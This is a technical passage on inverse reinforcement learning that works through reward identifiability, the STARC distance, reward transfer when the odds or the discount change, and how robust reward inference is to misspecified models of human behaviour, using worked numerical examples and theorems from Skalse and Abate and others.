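Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had proved this for MCE agents whose rewards depend on the state and action. They show that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any choice of v, exactly one reward produces that policy with v as its soft value. They also count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy determines only n(k − 1) of these numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so n remain free. In the running example, the agent chooses between two actions in three states, so there are six expected rewards and three observable gaps. The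 three free numbers are the values of s0, the state after A and the state after B. The observer can set the last of these to its true value of 1.2, to 0 or to 1,000, and still fit the policy.

This is less of a problem if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. Under either model, all compatible rewards rank policies in the same order. If the observer has the right β or α, these rewards also give the same answer for how much better one policy is than another. For example, going to A is better by 0.9 than going to B and taking the worse action, whatever values the observer guessed.

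An optimal agent reveals only which actions are best. In each of the three states with a choice, the first action, the second, or both can be best, which gives 27 possible patterns. There are infinitely many orderings of policies, so some rewards that order policies differently must share a pattern. Skalse and Abate show that this happens in every environment except one with a single state and two actions.

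Even the weaker standard depends on the observer learning every optimal action. If the agent always takes the first of two tied actions, it behaves after A just like an agent that strictly prefers the first. By Theorem 51, any version of the optimality model that sometimes leaves out a tied action fails to determine the optimal policies.

### Earlier steps

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper described the compatible rewards for optimal agents when rewards depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues studied MCE agents and rewards that also depend on the action. Skalse and Abate add the Boltzmann model and let rewards depend on the next state, which makes S'-redistribution relevant. Cao and colleagues remark that next-state rewards add no generality in a fixed environment, since they can be replaced with their averages. That is correct, but the averages depend on the transition probabilities, which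 may change.

Cao and colleagues also generalise a 2021 result by Kuno Kim and others on agents that stop after a fixed number of steps. Such an agent can reveal more about its reward because it behaves differently as the end approaches. Suppose a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 is at s0 and has one move left. Under the original rewards, A and B both give 0, so it picks B half the time. Under the rewards shaped by Φ = 1.2 at the state after B, choosing B gives an immediate reward of 1.08, so the agent picks B with probability 0.746. An observer who sees the last move as well as the usual behaviour can tell the two reward functions apart, assuming the agent's preferences don't change as time runs out.

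### The STARC distance

The obvious way of measuring how far apart two rewards are is misleading. If one subtracts two rewards and squares the differences, a reward and 100 times the same reward are far apart although they order all policies alike. A reward with tiny payoffs and its negative are close together although they disagree about everything. The STARC distance (short for "standardised reward comparison") removes the irrelevant differences first. Skalse and Abate's main version works like this:

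1. Among all the rewards that differ from R by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Scale it to length 1, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and halve the ordinary distance between the two results.

If the angle between two standardised rewards is θ, their distance is sin(θ/2). It is 0 when the rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order.

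The justification is a pair of bounds on what a wrong reward can cost. Let J1 be a policy's expected return under R1, and suppose that R2 ranks policy π2 at least as high as π1. Then

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U × (max J1 − min J1) × d(R1, R2),

where d is the distance and U is a constant for the environment. So a small distance guarantees a small loss, as a fraction of the most there is to lose. There is also a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant: some pair of policies with this ranking really does lose that much. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The constants vary between environments, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean a loss of 10 per cent.

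For a Boltzmann or MCE agent, all compatible rewards are at distance 0 from each other in the original environment. For optimal agents, the distance varies. Suppose a single state has three actions with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. A learned reward of 1, 0.9 and 0 has the same best action, but its distance from the true reward is 0.46. Two rewards that agree on the best action here can be almost 0.87 apart. This happens, for example, when one ranks the second action just below the first and the third far behind, and the other swaps the second and third. Skalse and Abate don't calculate this maximum for larger environments, but they expect it to usually be large.

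### What happens when the odds change

Learning a reward is appealing largely because a machine can in principle use it to decide what to do in a new environment, whereas a copied policy is tied to the environment where the expert acted. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy forecasts. People change how they make decisions when a government changes the rules they live under. A forecaster who has only fitted their old decisions will therefore get the new ones wrong, and needs to know what people were trying to achieve.

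Freedom in the reward that did no harm in the original environment can do a lot of harm in a new one. Suppose a person can take a safe payoff of 1 or a gamble at even odds. They might be indifferent to how the gamble turns out, so that it pays 0 either way, or they might care intensely, so that it pays 100 if they win and −100 if they lose. The gamble's expected reward is 0 in both cases, so a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 picks the safe option with the same probability, e/(e + 1) = 0.731. An observer therefore can't tell which reward the person has, however many of these choices they watch.

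Now let the chance of winning rise to 51 per cent. For the indifferent person the gamble is still worth 0, and the safe option is best. For the other it is worth

0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2,

and the gamble is best. With one choice between two actions, these are opposite preferences, so the STARC distance between the two rewards jumps from 0 to 1.

Larger stakes can make up for a smaller change in the odds. If the chance of winning is p, a gamble for ±x has an expected value of (2p − 1)x, which exceeds 1 when x is above 1/(2p − 1). This threshold is 50 when p is 51 per cent, 500 when p is 50.1 per cent and 5,000 when p is 50.01 per cent.

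The general proof works the same way. It considers any action whose outcome probabilities differ between the old and new environments. The observer's data fix the action's average reward under the old probabilities. Misleading the observer requires rewards that keep this average but have some other, freely chosen average under the new probabilities. These two requirements are linear equations, and they always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. Theorem 52 therefore holds for every behavioural model that S'-redistribution doesn't affect, including all three standard ones. Under these models, if the transition function changes at all, the data no longer determine even the optimal policies.

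Theorem 53 is the version for distances. In the new environment, every class of compatible rewards has a STARC diameter of 1, the largest possible. This is because some rewards are invisible in the old environment but not in the new one, such as a reward for winning or losing the gamble. If a huge positive or negative multiple of such a reward is added to the true reward, it outweighs the true reward, so the two sums point in nearly opposite directions.

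Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it lands directly right, upper right or lower right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for every move with a rightward part and −1 for every move with a leftward part. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to move right earns an average of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second reward, the same as under the first, and trying to move up or down earns an average of 0 under both. If the floor is dry and every move goes straight, the robot should go right under the first reward and left under the second.

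Transitions that never happened during learning cause an even simpler problem. Suppose that in the new environment, B leads to the state that A leads to one time in a hundred. Under the true rewards, B is then worth 1.078, still more than A's 0.9. But the observer's data were equally compatible with a reward of −100 for that transition, which would lower B's value to 0.078.

### What happens when the discount changes

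An observer may also want to use a learned reward with a different discount, for instance to have a machine plan further ahead than the person it learned from. Here potential shaping does the damage. In the running example, shape the true rewards at γ = 0.9 with a potential of Φ at the state after B. Choosing B then pays 0.9Φ, and the better action there pays 1.2 − Φ. At γ = 0.9, B is worth

0.9Φ + 0.9(1.2 − Φ) = 1.08,

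as before. At γ = 0.95 it is worth

0.9Φ + 0.95(1.2 − Φ) = 1.14 − 0.05Φ,

while A is worth 0.95. The true reward has Φ = 0 and makes B the better choice. But B loses to A as soon as 0.05Φ exceeds 0.19, which means that Φ is above 3.8. With Φ = 5, for example, choosing B pays 4.5 and the better action afterwards pays −3.8. This person is indistinguishable from the original at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.95 B is worth only 0.89.

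Shaping at 0.9 gives an early gain and a later loss, which no longer cancel at a discount of 0.95 because the later loss counts for more. As with the gamble, a smaller change needs larger numbers. Φ has to be above 18.2 if the new discount is 0.91, and above 180.2 if it is 0.901. For a discount below 0.9, a large negative potential has the same effect.

Theorems 54 and 55 show that, for any model that potential shaping doesn't affect, a change of discount leaves the optimal policies undetermined, and every class of compatible rewards again has a diameter of 1. The one condition is that in at least one state, the agent's action affects which state comes next. Otherwise the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount is irrelevant.

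### How bad is a distance of 1?

The theorems apply "however small the change" because they put no limit on payoffs. If an observer knows that, for every person, the gamble's stakes are at most 50 times the safe payoff, the observer can be sure that the safe option is still best at 51 per cent. The limit has to be relative to the safe payoff, because if that payoff were 0.01, stakes of ±1 would be enough to reverse the choice.

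A diameter of 1 also describes the worst pair of rewards in a class. For example, a program biased towards small payoffs would return 0 for both outcomes of the gamble, which is right for the indifferent person but badly wrong for the gambler. Even when the distance is near 1, the learned reward can still be right about some choices. If the new environment changes the outcome of one action in one state, choices that can't lead to that action keep their true values up to shaping. The distance is large because the possible error at that one action is far larger than everything else. This should still worry anyone who plans to use the reward without checking it, because an optimiser will seek out that action if the learned reward overrates it.

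### Restricting the reward

One remedy is to require rewards to depend only on the state and the action. This rules out S'-redistribution, but it works only if the true reward has that form, and the gambler's reward does not.

The restriction also makes potential shaping more dangerous. If rewards can depend on the next state, a shaped reward pays γΦ(s') for whichever state the agent actually reaches, and Ng, Harada and Russell's result says that it keeps the same optimal policies under any transition function. A program without next-state rewards has to store the average of γΦ(S') instead, which it calculates with the old probabilities. Shape the running example with Φ = −2 at the state after B, so that choosing B pays −1.8 and the actions afterwards pay 3.2 and 2. In the original environment B is still worth 1.08. Now suppose B leads to the state after A one time in ten. Under the true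 rewards B is worth 1.062, more than A's 0.9, but under the learned ones it is worth

−1.8 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.882,

so the learned reward favours A.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state restricts shaping much further. AIRL uses this idea and aims to learn rewards that are "disentangled" from the environment. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates AIRL's definition: a learned reward is disentangled, for a given set of transition functions, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every one of them.

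The agent's degree of control determines whether its behaviour in one environment is enough to find a state-only reward. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. Stacking the differences T_{a1} − T_a for all the other actions a gives a matrix whose rank is the number of independent ways in which the agent's choices affect where it goes. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022), an MCE agent's behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if this rank is one less than the number of states. The running example has four states, counting the end state, so the rank would have to be 3, but it is only 1 because only the first move affects where the agent goes. We could therefore learn from the state-only version that the state after B was better by 0.2, but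 not the level of either state's reward.

### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Cao and colleagues propose observing the same reward at work under two discounts, or in two sufficiently different environments. The running example shows how this helps. Let u be the extra immediate reward for choosing B instead of A, and let v be how much more the best action after B pays than the best action after A. At discount γ, the value of B exceeds that of A by

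u + γv.

Observing a person who acts as a Boltzmann agent with γ = 0.9 reveals that u + 0.9v = 0.18. The observer can't tell whether u = 0 and v = 0.2, or u = 1.08 and v = −1. If the observer also sees the same person act with γ = 0.95, this gives u + 0.95v = 0.19. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.05v = 0.01, so v = 0.2 and u = 0. The person therefore gets nothing extra from going to B, which no amount of data from a single discount factor could establish.

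Cao and colleagues' general condition is hard to check, so Rolland and colleagues replace it with an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix. From one MCE agent, the observer can work out the reward except for one unknown value per state. A second agent with the same reward adds another unknown per state, but the two expressions for the reward must agree for every state and action. With |S| states, this gives a system of linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour in this setting, so one unknown always remains. The observer can recover the reward up to that constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

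When the two agents differ only in their discounts, the condition reduces to the one for state-only rewards, so it fails in the running example. The observer learns u and v from the second discount, but a person who gets 0.9 from either first move, and correspondingly less afterwards, would behave no differently at either discount. This ambiguity may not matter, because an observer who knows u and v can work out u + γv for any third discount and choose correctly between A and B. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward compatible with two agents yields an optimal policy in a third environment, even if the reward remains ambiguous.

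Some parts of the reward can't be recovered from any number of agents. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of anyone's actions, the reward is unidentifiable, even up to a constant. How much a person enjoys sunshine never affects what they do, because all their options come with the same weather. This matters only if the learned reward is used where actions do affect that part of the state, as a thermostat affects the temperature in a house.

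They also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Using fewer features makes the weights easier to find but increases the risk of leaving out something the person cares about.

### From exact policies to limited data

These results assume that the observer knows each agent's exact policy. With limited data, whether the discounts are "sufficiently different" is a matter of degree. The estimate of v is the difference between two gaps divided by the difference between the discounts, and each gap has the standard error of about 2/√n given earlier. Reducing the standard error of v to 0.1 takes about 320,000 moves at each discount when the discounts are 0.9 and 0.95, and about 5,000 when they are 0.9 and 0.5.

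Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a starker example for MCE agents, with two states and a true reward of 1 for being in the second state. The agent's actions have no effect in the first environment and a slight effect in the second, of size β (here a probability, unrelated to the Boltzmann parameter). The rank condition holds for every β above zero, so exact knowledge of the experts' policies in both environments would determine the reward up to a constant. But when β is small, the experts are also nearly optimal for the negative of the true reward, so an algorithm that tolerates small errors could return that negative. In a third environment, where the agent fully controls what happens in one of the states, a policy optimized for the negative reward falls short of the best possible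 total of reward and entropy by about 4.81. The reward alone can total at most 10.

They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. In each environment, the rewards compatible with the expert form a flat sheet in the space of all rewards, and limited data blur the sheet into a slab. The true reward lies where the two slabs overlap. If the sheets cross at a wide angle the overlap is small, and if they are nearly parallel it is long and thin, so rewards far from the truth fit both experts. Suppose that both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward. Theorem 3.10 then guarantees that its optimal policy in any environment is within

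ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

of optimal for the true reward, where θ measures the angle between the sheets and η and σ are constants. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times worse.

The main weakness of the bound is that its constants can be very large. For ordinary entropy, it contains a factor of exp(2R/(τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward and τ here is the weight on entropy. With R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is e^20, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the bounds as sufficient conditions for the worst case. Their experiments support the result about the angle. Two simulated experts crossed a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. The learned reward was then tested in two new settings, one with a south wind and one with no wind but relabelled actions. Stronger winds made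 the experts' two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better.

In 2023 the same two researchers showed that a reward learned from one environment can't transfer exactly to all nearby ones unless the class of rewards is restricted. The paper's Theorem 3.11 shows that a reward learned from a single expert does transfer approximately. The error is at most a constant times the larger of two terms, one for the expert's apparent suboptimality and one equal to D² sin²(θ_max). Here θ_max is the largest angle between the old and new environments' sheets, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the program considers. This is consistent with Theorem 53 because the assumptions differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use rewards that depend only on states and actions, which excludes the gambler, and they keep D finite, which excludes arbitrarily large potentials.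 They also measure the loss in absolute terms, while STARC measures it relative to the gap in reward between the best and worst policies.

### Choosing where to watch

If some pairs of environments are so much more informative than others, an observer who can choose should choose carefully. A robotics laboratory can cheaply alter the weight or friction of an object, but each demonstration needs a skilled operator. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present a method for this situation, with two phases:

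1. The program requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward.
2. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would tell it most about the parts of the reward it is least sure of, and asks for demonstrations there.

The first phase is necessary because how informative an environment is depends on the reward, which is still unknown. After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. In the experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. In theory, the first phase must be long, growing with the fourth power of the number of steps in a demonstration, but a much shorter one worked well in practice.

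The guarantee requires an MCE expert with a known entropy weight, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions. If the expert departs from the model, this adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. As with all methods that combine environments, the guarantee also assumes that the expert wants the same thing in each one. That is plausible for an operator stacking heavier or lighter boxes, but less so for a commuter who moves to another city, whose tastes may change too.

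For environments outside the available set, the loss shrinks at the same rate but only down to a fixed minimum. Some such limit is unavoidable, because a new environment can depend on a part of the reward that no number of demonstrations in the available environments would reveal.

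## What happens to every algorithm in a family when its model is wrong?

People don't follow any of the standard models exactly. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found observable differences between human data and data generated with these models. In practice, the assumed model f therefore differs from the process g that produced the behaviour. An algorithm still looks for a reward R_H with f(R_H) = g(R*), but the true reward R* may not be a solution.

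### A Boltzmann observer and an MCE agent

Suppose the agent in the running example is an MCE agent with α = 1, and the observer knows its policy exactly but assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Under the Boltzmann model, the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their optimal action values. The log-odds of B against A are 1.317 − 1.524 = −0.207, so the observer concludes that A is worth 0.207 more than B.

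If the observer also knows that the first moves give no reward and that both actions after A give a reward of 1, then A is worth 0.9 and B must be worth 0.693. The better action after B therefore seems to give a reward of 0.693 / 0.9 = 0.77, but its true reward is 1.2. This error makes A look like the best first move when B is actually better. A machine that acts on the learned reward gets 0.9 instead of 1.08, a loss of one sixth.

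The Boltzmann model leaves out the possible slip after B and the lower entropy there, so the observer has to explain the same behaviour with a lower payoff.

Changing the algorithm doesn't help. With enough data, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler and the neural network of Bajgar and colleagues both find rewards whose softmax matches the observed policy, and every such reward makes A better by 0.207. A prior can move payoffs between the first and second moves but can't change this gap. Assuming a different β divides the gap by β, so the rewards still make A better.

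The observer would have named the right first move if α had been below about 0.30, because the agent would then have favoured B. But an MCE agent's behaviour depends only on the ratio of its rewards to α. An agent with α = 0.1 and payoffs a tenth as large acts exactly like the one above, so the observer gets some agents wrong at every α.

Swapping the models produces the opposite mistake. If the actions after B have rewards of 0.8 and −0.4, a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 prefers A with log-odds of 0.18. An observer who assumes the MCE model with α = 1 expects the lower entropy after B to push the agent towards A more strongly than this. The observer therefore infers that the better action after B has a reward of 1.23 and that B is the best first move.

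### What it means to tolerate a wrong model

Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if f and g meet the four requirements introduced earlier, which depend on when two rewards count as equivalent. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds a version that uses a distance between rewards and a permitted error ε.

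| Requirement | Equivalence version | Distance version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Success on agents that follow g | If f(R1) = g(R2), then R1 and R2 are equivalent | If f(R1) = g(R2), then R1 and R2 are at most ε apart |
| 2. No impossible data | f can produce every policy that g produces | The same |
| 3. Success on agents that follow f | If f(R1) = f(R2), then R1 and R2 are equivalent | If f(R1) = f(R2), then R1 and R2 are at most ε apart |
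| 4. A real difference | f and g are different | The same |

Requirement 1 is the point of the definition, and requirement 2 ensures the program's equation has a solution. Requirement 3, as before, excludes lucky successes. Requirement 4 is only a matter of wording, since it would be odd to call a model robust to misspecification with itself. All of them apply to every possible reward, so a single bad pair of rewards makes f fail.

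The distance version distinguishes small errors from large ones. In the example, the STARC distance between the true and learned rewards is about 0.12, on a scale where 1 means opposite orderings. The equivalence version counts the same error as a failure because the two rewards have different optimal policies. Neither version is obviously better. A small distance limits how much reward a machine can lose, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine picks the right first move.

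Under the distance version, a wrong model can have a smaller worst-case error than the right one, though by no more than a factor of two (Lemma 17). Suppose that two rewards 2ε apart lead real agents to behave identically, and that a wrong model f attributes this behaviour to a reward halfway between them. An observer who assumes f is always within ε of the truth, while one who assumes the correct model g could return the wrong one of the two rewards and be off by 2ε. This can't happen under the equivalence version, where if an observer who assumes f succeeds on data from g, one who assumes g does too. Also under the equivalence version, if two models can produce the same policies and the first tolerates the second, then the second tolerates the first. This isn't always true under the distance version.

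### Which wrong models does f tolerate?

One lemma answers this question for every model that meets requirement 3. Call a change to rewards harmless if it turns every reward R into an equivalent reward t(R). The lemma states that f tolerates g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R,

for some harmless t, with g different from f. In other words, each agent must act as f predicts for somebody whose reward differs only in ways that the user doesn't care about.

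The proof takes a few lines.

- Suppose g(R) = f(t(R)) with t harmless. Every policy that g produces is then one that f can produce. If f(R1) = g(R2), then f(R1) = f(t(R2)), so requirement 3 makes R1 equivalent to t(R2), which is equivalent to R2.
- Suppose f tolerates g. For each R, requirement 2 provides a reward that f maps to the policy g(R). Call one such reward t(R). By requirement 1 it is equivalent to R, so t is harmless, and g(R) = f(t(R)) by construction.

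A program based on f would infer the reward t(R) for an agent whose real reward is R. For the Boltzmann observer above, t turns payoffs of 1.2 and 0 after B into 0.77 and −0.43. That changes the best first move, so the Boltzmann model doesn't tolerate MCE agents.

The lemma also holds for distances if "harmless" means moving each reward by at most ε, and if any two rewards with the same policy under f are at distance 0. The Boltzmann and MCE models satisfy the second condition. If rewards with the same policy are only guaranteed to be within ε of each other, the two errors can total as much as 2ε.

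For these two models, Skalse and Abate also work out how far t may move a reward. Changes that preserve the ordering of policies are free. Beyond those, t may change the reward by at most sin(2 arcsin ε) times its length after standardisation, which for ε = 0.1 is about 20 per cent. (The conference paper has ε/2 in place of ε. That appears to be a slip, because the distance already includes a factor of one half, and the longer article has the corrected formula.)

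The lemma also shows when a model tolerates no error. If f gives two rewards the same policy exactly when the user's standard counts them as equivalent, then a harmless change t never alters the policy. In that case f(t(R)) always equals f(R), so there is no wrong model to tolerate. If f instead gives two equivalent rewards different policies, swapping those policies produces a wrong model that f tolerates. A model therefore has room for error only if its policies depend on something the user doesn't need to know. The lemma implies that less ambiguous models should be more robust, although Skalse and Abate comment that they should be less robust.

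### Results for the standard models

| Assumed model | Agents it tolerates if the optimal policies must be right | Agents it tolerates if the whole ordering must be right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann | Any that take every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often | Boltzmann agents with any β |
| MCE | MCE agents with any α, and others with no simple description | MCE agents with any α |
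| Optimality | None | None |

A Boltzmann observer who only needs the optimal policies can be wrong about the agent in the most ways (Theorem 56). The observer takes logarithms of the action probabilities, so it always ranks the agent's most frequent action in each state as the most valuable. This ranking is right whenever the agent takes its best actions most often, however its mistakes are distributed. Where several actions are tied for best, the agent has to take them equally often.

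This is a much weaker assumption than the softmax formula, but many people violate it. Someone who procrastinates may choose the tempting option more often than the one that serves their goals. Any Boltzmann algorithm would then infer that they prefer to put things off. The condition fails when an observer most wants to separate what a person wants from what they usually do.

Getting the full ordering right is harder. Consider an agent that takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random, splitting ties evenly. When one of two actions is better, the agent takes it with probability 0.95, so the log-odds are log 19 = 2.94 both at s0 and after B. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 infers that choosing A loses 2.94 in return, and that going to B and then taking the worse action loses 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65. The true losses are 0.18 and 1.08. The observer infers the right optimal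 policy but ranks these two mistakes in the wrong order.

By Theorem 57, a wrong β is the only error that leaves the ordering intact. This follows from the lemma, because of the three kinds of change that preserve the ordering, only multiplication by a positive constant affects a Boltzmann policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer who assumes β = 1 while watching an agent with β = 2 learns rewards that are twice as large as the true ones but otherwise correct.

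The agent's β may depend on its reward in any way, but it has to be the same in every state. Suppose an agent is alert at s0, with β = 1, and tired by the second move, with β = 0.1. The log-odds after B are then 0.12 instead of 1.2. The observer concludes that the worse action there loses only 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108, less than the 0.18 lost by choosing A, which again reverses the order.

The MCE model tolerates a wrong α in the same way (Theorem 59). If only the optimal policies matter, the lemma allows other departures. Skalse and Abate don't characterise these, because they found no intuitive description of the agents involved.

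The optimality model tolerates no error under either standard (Theorem 58), because its classes are exactly the sets of rewards with the same optimal policies. If an agent takes the second-best action once in a thousand times, an observer who treats every action the agent takes as optimal will conclude that the best and second-best actions are equally good. The distance version helps little, because requirement 3 holds only if ε is at least as large as the greatest distance between two rewards with the same optimal actions, which was almost 0.87 in the earlier example with three actions.

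### A wrong discount

An observer who is unsure of β or α can guess and still get the right ordering. But a wrong guess about the discount can produce the wrong ordering, and the discount is just as hard to know. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely.

Suppose the agent discounts at γ2 but the observer assumes a different discount, γ1. If actions have some influence on the next state, no model unaffected by potential shaping is robust to this error for any ε below 0.5, however close γ1 and γ2 are (Theorem 74). This holds whichever discount γ3 one uses to compare the learned reward with the true one. Theorem 63 is the corresponding result for optimal policies.

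The proof notes that γ3 can't equal both γ1 and γ2. What follows in practice depends on which of them it differs from.

If γ3 differs from the agent's own discount, no program can succeed for every agent. As with transfer, two agents can behave identically at γ2 and have opposite preferences at γ3. Any program returns the same answer for both, and that answer is at least 1/2 away from one agent's preferences.

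If γ3 is the agent's own discount, the theorem depends on requirement 3, and the choice among compatible rewards matters a great deal. Suppose a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 has the original payoffs and discounts at 0.9, while the observer assumes 0.95. As before, let u be the extra immediate reward for choosing B, and v how much more the best action after B pays than the best action after A. The observer knows only that u + 0.95v = 0.18. Consider two programs that both fit the data:

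- one returns u = 0.18 and v = 0, which at the true discount makes B better by 0.18, as it should be;
- the other returns u = −4.57 and v = 5, which at the true discount makes B worse by 0.07.

In this situation, the observer can always find a good answer by giving the best action in each state a reward of 0 and every other action a reward equal to minus the loss inferred from its log-odds. The best achievable return from any state is then 0, so the discount doesn't affect the optimal value of any action. This reward fits the data at the assumed discount. At the agent's real discount, it has the same Boltzmann policy as the true reward, and therefore the same ordering of policies.

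Such a program is right about every Boltzmann agent whose β it knows, if the user judges the result at the agent's own discount. It still doesn't count as robust, because under requirement 3 it must also succeed on agents who actually discount at 0.95 when the user judges the result at 0.9. The definition therefore hides a difference that a designer could use to compare algorithms. The gain is limited, though, because the rule only restates how strongly the person favours each action, so it doesn't help predict what they would want in a different environment.

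Assuming the wrong discount can also be harmless if the user applies it consistently. Under any reward a Boltzmann program returns, the optimal actions at the assumed discount are the ones the agent takes most often, which are the agent's true optimal actions. A user who both learns and plans with a discount of 0.95 will therefore find the right policy in the original environment. Problems arise when someone learns with one discount and plans with another.

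### Wrong beliefs about chance

Theorems 62 and 73 give the same results for a wrong transition function, under any model that S'-redistribution doesn't affect. Suppose a person can take a safe payoff of 1 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.51 and −100 otherwise. The gamble is worth 2, so with β = 1 the person picks it with probability 0.731. An observer who believes the odds are even infers that the winning and losing payoffs average 2. They average 0, so the true reward is incompatible with the person's behaviour under the observer's beliefs.

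If the odds become even, the person should take the safe payoff, but the gamble is better under the learned reward. We can't correct this error from behaviour alone, because someone who enjoys gambling, and gets 2 whether they win or lose, would have behaved identically at 51 per cent and should still gamble at even odds.

Skalse and Abate mention an algorithm by Viano and colleagues (2021) that aims to be more robust to wrong transition functions. It can do so without contradicting Theorem 73, because the theorem only rules out a guarantee that covers every reward function. The theorem's counterexamples need larger stakes as the error in the odds gets smaller. If all payoffs lie between −10 and 10 and the observer is wrong about a gamble's odds by one percentage point, the gamble's expected payoff is off by at most 0.2. The error can then reverse a choice between the gamble and a safe payoff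 only if their expected payoffs are within 0.2 of each other. An algorithm can use such limits, for instance by choosing a policy that does reasonably well under every transition function close to the assumed one. That protects the user from a bad policy, but it doesn't show whether the person wants the prize or likes gambling.

### Small errors in the policy

Perhaps a model could be slightly wrong in some other way and still lead to nearly correct rewards. Skalse and Abate call g a δ-perturbation of f if the two models' policies are within δ of each other for every reward. They ask whether f is robust to all δ-perturbations whose policies f can produce. The question also matters when an observer has the right model but limited data, because their estimate of the policy will be slightly off.

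Theorem 71 gives a condition that depends only on f: rewards more than ε apart must always lead to policies more than δ apart. To see why this is necessary, suppose that two rewards R1 and R2 are more than ε apart but f gives them policies within δ of each other. If g swaps those two policies and otherwise agrees with f, then g is a δ-perturbation of f, and an observer who assumes f will mistake each reward for the other.

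No continuous model, including the Boltzmann and MCE models, meets the condition for any ε below 1 and any positive δ (Theorem 72). This is because opposite rewards can lead to almost identical policies. For example, if some policies score higher than others under a reward R, and k is a tiny positive number, then kR and −kR are at distance 1, but both make a Boltzmann agent choose actions almost uniformly at random.

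Skalse and Abate consider the objection that hardly anyone has preferences this faint, and that a minimum size for rewards would exclude them. They reply with Theorem 84, which adds the same large shaping term F to both rewards. The proof picks an R that, as a vector, is at right angles to every reward that consists only of potential shaping. By Pythagoras, kR + F and −kR + F then both have squared length k²|R|² + |F|², so a large enough F makes both rewards meet any minimum size.

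The reply works against a minimum on the raw size of rewards, but it assumes that every reward of some fixed size is allowed, so it doesn't cover several more useful restrictions. An observer might have a short list of candidate rewards, or know that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features that don't allow large potentials. One could also require a minimum size after removing shaping and redistribution, which would exclude kR + F directly.

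That last restriction isn't enough by itself, because very strong preferences also produce similar policies. Suppose a single state offers three actions, with rewards of 0, −20 and −40 for one person and 0, −40 and −20 for another. With β = 1, each person chooses something other than the first action only about two times in a billion, even though the distance between their rewards is 0.5.

If standardised rewards are neither too small nor too large, the Boltzmann and MCE models do tolerate small perturbations. The upper limit on size keeps every probability away from zero, so a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the log-probabilities and in the reward they imply. The lower limit keeps this change small after the reward is scaled to length 1. For example, if one of two actions is always better by at least 1, a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes it with probability at least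 0.731. An error would have to shift that probability by more than 0.23 to mislead an observer about which action is better.

### A more favourable bound

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too construct small adversarial biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under further assumptions, they show that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They report that experiments on discrete and continuous control tasks, using simulated and human data, support their theory.

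Many of their results assume strong log-concavity, meaning the log-likelihood has a single peak and curves downwards at or above some minimum rate, so a small error in the data can't move the peak far. For a Boltzmann choice between two actions with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one action. It is 0.25 when the actions are equally good, 0.105 when their values differ by 2, and about 0.00005 when they differ by 10. If the difference is known to be at most 2, an error of one percentage point in the choice frequency shifts the estimate by at most 0.01 / 0.105 = 0.095. Without such a limit, the curvature can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no single bound covers every case.

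The log-likelihood is flat in the directions of potential shaping, because shaped rewards predict the same behaviour. Strong log-concavity therefore can't hold for a program that searches all reward functions. It can hold only for a smaller class in which different rewards always lead to different behaviour. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward and for leaving open whether we should expect strong log-concavity in typical problems.

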